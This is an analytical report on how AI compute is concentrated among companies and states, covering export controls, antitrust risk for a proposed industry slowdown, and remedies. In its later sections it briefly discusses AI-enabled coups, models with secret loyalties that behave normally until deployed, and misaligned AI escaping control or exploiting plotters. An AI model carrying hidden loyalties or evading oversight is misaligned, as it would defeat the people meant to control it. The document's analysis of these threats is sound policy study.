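Most critics of the bill had other concerns. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that the bill would damage the world market for American chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the bill would also cover older, weakened chips that pose no security threat. Redirecting those chips would do little for American buyers, who don't want them. Supporters had a better case with newer chips. MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* points out that Nvidia was then developing the B30A,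 a chip for China that was faster than an H100.

Congress dropped the act from the final defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, so it can't have affected who owns compute today. A year later, Nvidia sells few chips to China that could be redirected. Its current forecast assumes no data-center compute revenue from China, secwatch.observer reports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) puts Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips there at $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, equal to about 2% of its data-center revenue.

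Faisal also reports that congressional leaders have agreed to use this year's defense bill to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia already can't sell those chips to China, so the ban would mainly prevent a future administration decision to let some of the supply go there.

### Other reasons for the rise to 71%

Akimitsu, drawing on work by the economist Carl Shapiro, cautions that we can't identify the cause of a rise in concentration from the rise alone, since efficient companies can also gain share by winning customers. The hyperscalers' share of the world's compute rose by 8 percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025, and several causes could each explain part of that increase.

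The fall in China's share explains some of the rise in the hyperscalers' share, at least in data that exclude smuggled chips. Subtracting the H20s from China's official Nvidia purchases leaves about 180,000 H100e that Chinese customers bought before 2024, or 7% of the 2.5 million in the world early that year. Huawei had sold at most another 120,000, so China's share was between 7% and 12%. By the end of 2025 it was about 5% in the same data. If everyone else's shares had grown in proportion, the hyperscalers' share would have risen from 63% to between 64% and 68%.

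The low end is more likely, because Huawei probably sold most of those 120,000 H100e during 2024. With smuggled chips included, China's share was about 10% at the end of 2025, so it had fallen by 2 points at most and may have risen. Any decline would then explain little more than 1 of the 8 points.

In-house chips are a stronger explanation. Without Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips, the hyperscalers would own 9.1 million of 14.9 million H100e, or 61%. Export controls have little to do with the growth of these chips, since Google and Amazon designed them to avoid paying Nvidia's prices. The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales rose from about 53% to about 60%, but this accounts for at most 4 or 5 points of the increase, and part of that overlaps with China's decline.

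Cheap capital helped the hyperscalers buy more from Nvidia. If a hyperscaler can borrow at 5% and a neocloud at 9%, the neocloud pays $1,240 more in interest per H100e each year on a data center that costs $31,000 per H100e, as Abilene does. If it rents out each H100e 80% of the time at $2 an hour, it earns about $14,000 a year, so the extra interest takes 9% of its revenue. Neoclouds still grew faster than hyperscalers in 2026, when Nvidia was guaranteeing some of the neoclouds' obligations.

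Access to power also gave some companies an advantage, especially Oracle. It leased over 2 gigawatts of data-center capacity in the United States between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company, according to a SemiAnalysis finding cited by Epoch AI. Oracle's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue rose from about 5% to 7–8% over roughly the same period, which would add 1 to 2 percentage points to the hyperscalers' share of the world's compute. Microsoft, also a hyperscaler, lacked this advantage and had chips that it couldn't plug in.

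### Concentration among Chinese companies

The best evidence on ownership within China covers only two companies and one year. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s. Epoch AI's total for H20s that year is 963,000:

460,000 ÷ 963,000 ≈ 48%

Two companies may therefore have bought almost half of China's main legal supply of foreign chips. Some of the chips may have been other models for use abroad, which would lower that share. Without a similar estimate from before the controls, it is impossible to tell whether scarcity caused this concentration. ByteDance and Tencent run some of China's largest apps and would be major buyers even without the controls.

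Scarcity probably helps the largest companies in some ways. They can afford to pay double for smuggled chips or rent whole data centers in Malaysia. The November rule also favors Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent because it exempts recommendation systems, which they rely on heavily. A startup such as Moonshot that needs foreign chips to train language models gets no such exemption.

Other effects of scarcity could spread compute more widely. Smugglers sell through many small dealers, so a company without a large official allocation can still buy a few servers. Local governments and state-owned telecom companies have also built data centers that smaller firms can use. Beijing reportedly told large technology companies, which had the most to lose, to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

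Huawei's position is different because it mainly sells chips. Its large data center at Horinger holds only about 4% of China's compute. But demand for its chips exceeds supply, so Huawei can decide which Chinese companies get them, much as Nvidia does elsewhere. The controls have very likely made China more dependent on Huawei as a supplier, even if they haven't made chip ownership more concentrated.

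### Data that would separate the causes

The most useful evidence would be each company's chip purchases by quarter, with sales to China listed separately. Researchers could then compare purchases before and after each rule change, as in the rough test for April 2025. The table shows what they should find under each explanation.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Redirected chips go mainly to hyperscalers | Their share of sales outside China rises when controls tighten and falls when they loosen |
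| Approval and compliance costs hold back small firms | Small applicants wait longer for licenses or abandon more foreign projects |
| Foreign customers rent from American clouds | Hyperscalers' rentals to a country rise when its companies lose the right to buy |
| Cheap capital | Neoclouds catch up when their borrowing costs fall |
| In-house chips | Most of the rise disappears when only Nvidia and AMD chips count |
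| Access to power | Each company's purchases follow its new power capacity, whatever the export rules |

Nvidia and the Commerce Department already have much of this information. Nvidia uses its indirect customers' purchase orders and other records to estimate what they buy, and it now also collects neoclouds' customer lists. The Commerce Department knows who applied for licenses, how long they waited and what it decided. Publishing totals by company size would be enough for most of these tests and wouldn't reveal any single customer's orders.

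To tell whether export controls concentrated compute in fewer Chinese firms, researchers would need to know which companies bought Huawei's chips and the H20s, and how many AI chips each company had before October 2022. Epoch AI leaves the split of Huawei's chips among companies for future work. Official records would still omit smuggled chips.

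## Whether few holders make AI safer or more dangerous

A few companies and states hold most of the world's AI compute, and whether this is good depends mainly on which danger one considers. Having few holders makes it easier to keep small groups from misusing AI. It could also help the world slow down if AI systems began to escape human control. But concentration would make it easier for a few people to seize power with AI's help.

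### Why few holders might be safer

Much of the case for few holders goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and others. Its argument starts from the fact that chips are physical objects. A frontier training run needs thousands of them in a building that uses a lot of power, which makes the site possible for a government to find. Officials can count chips, and the hardware "makes it possible to exclude users from accessing AI chips", which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or finished models. A few companies dominate key steps in chipmaking, so a government that works with them can see who is developing advanced AI and influence who gets to build it.

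This argument depends more on having few suppliers than few owners. A government could in principle track chips from TSMC's factories to a thousand buyers, but inspecting and licensing five large owners would take far less work.

Fewer developers should also find it easier to reach an agreement. Five developers form 10 pairs that have to trust each other, while fifty form 1,225. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is:

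five developers: 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

fifty developers: 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

An agreement could cover more than a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources as ways to reduce catastrophic risks.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence between states in which a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance is met with preventive sabotage", ranging from a cyberattack to a strike on a data center. They also want to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Their deterrent needs at least two strong rivals, so it supports having a few holders rather than one. It also assumes that rivals can recognize a bid for dominance in time. From outside, a data center training a dangerous model may look much like one serving customers, and a state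 that guessed wrong could start a war.

The best reply to this argument is that a few developers can race as hard as many, or harder, since each has a real chance of winning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, describes the present situation as "a handful of unencumbered tech companies in an outright race" and considers it a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. So having few developers reduces racing only if they can agree to slow down or a government makes them.

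### The slowdown lawsuit

In 2026 the leading developers came closer than ever to such an agreement. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, according to a complaint described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Fifty companies would probably not have responded that quickly.

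Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly (*Buist v. Anthropic*, reported in Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want an injunction and damages of three times their losses. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer argues that AI will be more dangerous if private agreements between powerful companies govern its safety.

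The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company didn't need to wait for one, and its policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

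Executives who endorse the same idea in public haven't necessarily agreed to do anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that point to an agreement, since companies can act alike without one. The weeks of joint work may therefore help the plaintiffs more than the essay does, though companies can work together on safety without agreeing to delay a product.

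A real pause would carry more legal risk than these statements. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall in this category, and a pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

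Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A court might be more sympathetic when the risk is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market, but a company would find out only after years of litigation.

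Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the design of a pause affects its legal risk. Under the proposal, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause is the riskiest version. A version with intermediate risk would have each company sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

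Concentration therefore makes a pause easier to arrange but harder to defend under antitrust law. Under the rule of reason, a few small developers that agreed to pause could argue that customers had plenty of alternatives, but the four companies in the lawsuit couldn't easily do so.

They also couldn't pause frontier development on their own. They used only about a third of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, and Meta and the Chinese developers could have continued without them. Anthropic itself has warned, in a passage Felstead quotes, against a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically".

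### Whether to grant a waiver

The proposed waiver met opposition. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was speaking for himself when he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. But *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill.

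The Trump administration has given reasons that are hard to reconcile. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's view that the companies want to keep competitors out, but the president has said that strong regulation would bankrupt the same companies. Accounts of what the companies want also differ. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, while Law360 describes requests to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

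In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption, but many welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. Such a letter wouldn't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing.

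The Justice Department and the FTC could also address safety in their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000 and are now revising, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks.

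Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. He doesn't expect Congress to pass one soon. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. The first Trump administration used this provision in 2020 for medical supplies. A pause would fit it awkwardly, because Congress wrote it to help companies produce what national defense needs.

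An American antitrust waiver would not change European law. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Europe has nobody to ask for one. The EU's top antitrust official has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Why few holders might be dangerous

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI more broadly capable than humans would let a small group seize power. Today, anyone who attempts a coup needs help from many soldiers, officials and technicians, who can stop it if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check.

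Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The head of a company or government could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until it was running in, say, military equipment. Or a few senior people could keep sole access to a model with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking.

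Compute matters most for exclusive access. It determines how many copies of a model a developer can run, so a large lead in compute gives it a larger AI workforce as well as a better model. No developer had an overwhelming lead at the end of 2025. OpenAI, probably the largest user, had about 40% as much compute as the other four leading American developers combined. But AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one before rivals noticed.

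Spreading compute among more companies wouldn't remove the danger. Davidson and colleagues consider concentration within AI projects as well as between them. Ten developers of equal size would still be a threat if one person at each could secretly change what its models do.

Supporters of concentration can reply that auditors could check five developers for secret loyalties far more thoroughly than fifty. That argument is strong for a plot inside a company, if the auditors have access to its training records, but weak for a plot inside the government that sends the auditors. Giving a president more authority over AI companies would also make those companies more useful to a president who refused to leave office.

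Another reply is that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is the greater danger, and that dispersing compute would make it worse by adding competitors. But this danger overlaps with the danger of people using AI to seize power. Those people would have to trust the AI and couldn't ask many others to help control it, which a misaligned system could exploit.

Companies can also gain power without a coup, by shaping the rules meant to restrain them. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" had to deal with AI's risks. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, argues that his fears conveniently hurt his competitors. Karpf accepts that commercial races are dangerous but notes that Anthropic is currently winning this one. A company's self-interest doesn't make a rule bad, though, and it is better to judge the rule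 by whom it burdens. A rule that covers only the largest training runs falls mainly on the companies asking for it. Those companies are protected if every developer has to do the same paperwork.

### Dependence on other countries' compute

Dependence on the United States is a more immediate worry for most governments than a coup at an American AI company. If a country's hospitals, banks and army rely on foreign AI, its government will find it hard to resist the supplier's government in an unrelated dispute. Hardly any country can avoid this by switching providers, because roughly four-fifths of the world's AI compute is in the United States or held by American companies.

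But compute is only one source of bargaining power. The Netherlands has little of it, yet every leading chipmaker needs ASML's machines.

A modest reserve could protect a country against a sudden cutoff, and it would cost much less than frontier compute. OpenAI served around a billion people in 2025 with about half of its 1.74 million H100e. At the same ratio, a country of 10 million people would need:

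870,000 H100e × (10 million ÷ 1 billion) = 8,700 H100e

At Abilene's capital cost of $31,000 per H100e, that comes to about $270 million. The country would also need a model it was free to run. AI agents use far more compute than the chatbots of 2025, so the true cost could be several times higher, but many countries could still afford it. This would keep essential services running on a somewhat older model, but it would give these countries little influence over how the most capable AI develops.

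### Whether concentration will last

None of this would matter much if cheaper models soon spread the same capabilities to everyone. Suppose that a chip runs at 40% of its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then costs:

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ÷ 3,600 × $2 ≈ $69 million

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $70 million now would cost about $2.6 million in three years, even without better chips. Thousands of organizations could pay that, and people who download a finished model pay nothing for its training.

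The largest developers benefit from the same algorithms, however, and use them to train stronger models, so they keep their lead even as any given capability spreads. A model that can help design a pathogen is just as dangerous when a better one exists, so having few holders only gains time to prepare defenses against misuse. A group trying to seize power needs an advantage over everyone else, which the spread of older models does little to reduce. New chip suppliers could reduce that advantage, but Huawei will probably have too few chips to spare for export this decade.

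### How the answer depends on the threat

The table gives a judgment on how concentration among owners, users and states affects each of the three threats.

| Threat | Few owners | Few users | Few states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI at a leading developer | Helps a little: fewer companies can cut off its compute | Helps if developers can agree to slow down | Helps: fewer governments have to act |
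| Misuse by many small actors | Helps: cloud companies can screen customers | Helps until the capability spreads | Helps a little: fewer sets of rules |
| Seizure of power by a few | Harms if owners also develop the models | Harms most | Harms: other states can't resist |

The risk from misaligned AI may depend less on the number of developers than on the least careful developer. Three developers, one of them reckless, could be more dangerous than ten cautious ones.

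Screening by cloud companies works best against someone who wants to train a large model. A person who misuses a downloaded model may need only a single server, which is easy to rent under a false name or buy secondhand.

Having one company own the chips and another develop models on them offers some protection against a seizure of power. Oracle doesn't have OpenAI's models, and OpenAI can't run them at scale without chips that belong to others, so a plot at either company would need the other to cooperate or not notice. This check is weaker at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which own chips and also develop models on them. It would fail if one government could give orders to both the chip owner and the model developer.

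### Remedies that keep oversight but spread power

Governments may be able to reduce the dangers of having few holders while keeping the number small enough to supervise. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several outside parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems "from multiple independent providers", which would be possible with five leading developers but not with one. An army that used two developers' models would pay more for integration and testing, but no single company could disable or secretly control all of its systems.

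#### Reporting duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The duty to send these summaries is the most relevant to a coup, because plotters would have no reason to release their best model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies with that much revenue.

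Reporting is the cheapest of these remedies. If it cost a developer $2 million a year, that would be about 3% of the cost of one training run at the threshold. It gives officials information but no way to stop a dangerous project, and its effect on safety is unknown. Reporting rules can also be revoked quickly, as the Biden administration's were.

#### Public compute

In 2023 a US government task force estimated that a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to compute and data, would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Spending all of it on data centers at Abilene's cost per unit of compute would buy the equivalent of about 84,000 H100 chips, or 0.4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The real number would be lower because the budget also covers data, software and staff.

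A research cluster with the computing power of 84,000 H100 chips would barely change the concentration figures, but it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days at 40% of peak speed. University researchers could use it to train fairly large models and test developers' safety claims without asking a company for access. A smaller pilot version opened in January 2024 and has supported hundreds of projects, though that count doesn't measure whether they made AI safer.

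#### Shared international facilities

European countries already share supercomputers. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips roughly equivalent to H100s. It cost around €500 million, including several years of operation. That is no more per chip than the Abilene data center, so a joint public project doesn't have to be wasteful.

A shared facility that matched OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be a much larger undertaking:

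1.74 million H100e × $31,000 ≈ $54 billion

Supporters of a shared AI facility often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model. CERN spends somewhat more than 1 billion Swiss francs a year. The AI facility would fall behind quickly, since OpenAI has been at least tripling its compute spending each year. Even a facility that kept up would reduce racing only if companies joined it or governments limited their private projects. If it succeeded completely, it would be the only holder of frontier compute, and its effect on safety would depend on who could give it orders.

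#### Limits on cloud companies

Governments could forbid large cloud companies to develop frontier models, or split those that do. Dividing Google's 25% of the world's compute equally between two companies would lower the ownership index by:

25² − 2 × 12.5² ≈ 312 points

The world index would fall from 1,240–1,340 to roughly 930–1,030, near the line below which US agencies consider a market unconcentrated. But DeepMind could keep using as much compute as before by renting it. The split would create a check between the owner of the compute and its user, but use of compute would remain just as concentrated. The split would also take a long time. AT&T broke up in 1984, ten years after the US government sued it, and AI compute growing 2.5-fold a year would multiply nearly 10,000-fold over the same length of time.

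Milder limits can take effect sooner. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers. This should help ordinary businesses but would do little for a frontier developer during a chip shortage.

The Mercatus Center, an American research center that favors free markets, would instead relax a limit. It has asked the antitrust agencies for clearer guidance on companies that jointly develop the land, energy and buildings for data centers. Small developers that couldn't afford a large cluster alone might then build one together. They would have to avoid learning each other's product plans, or they could face the same kind of lawsuit as the companies that talked about slowing down.
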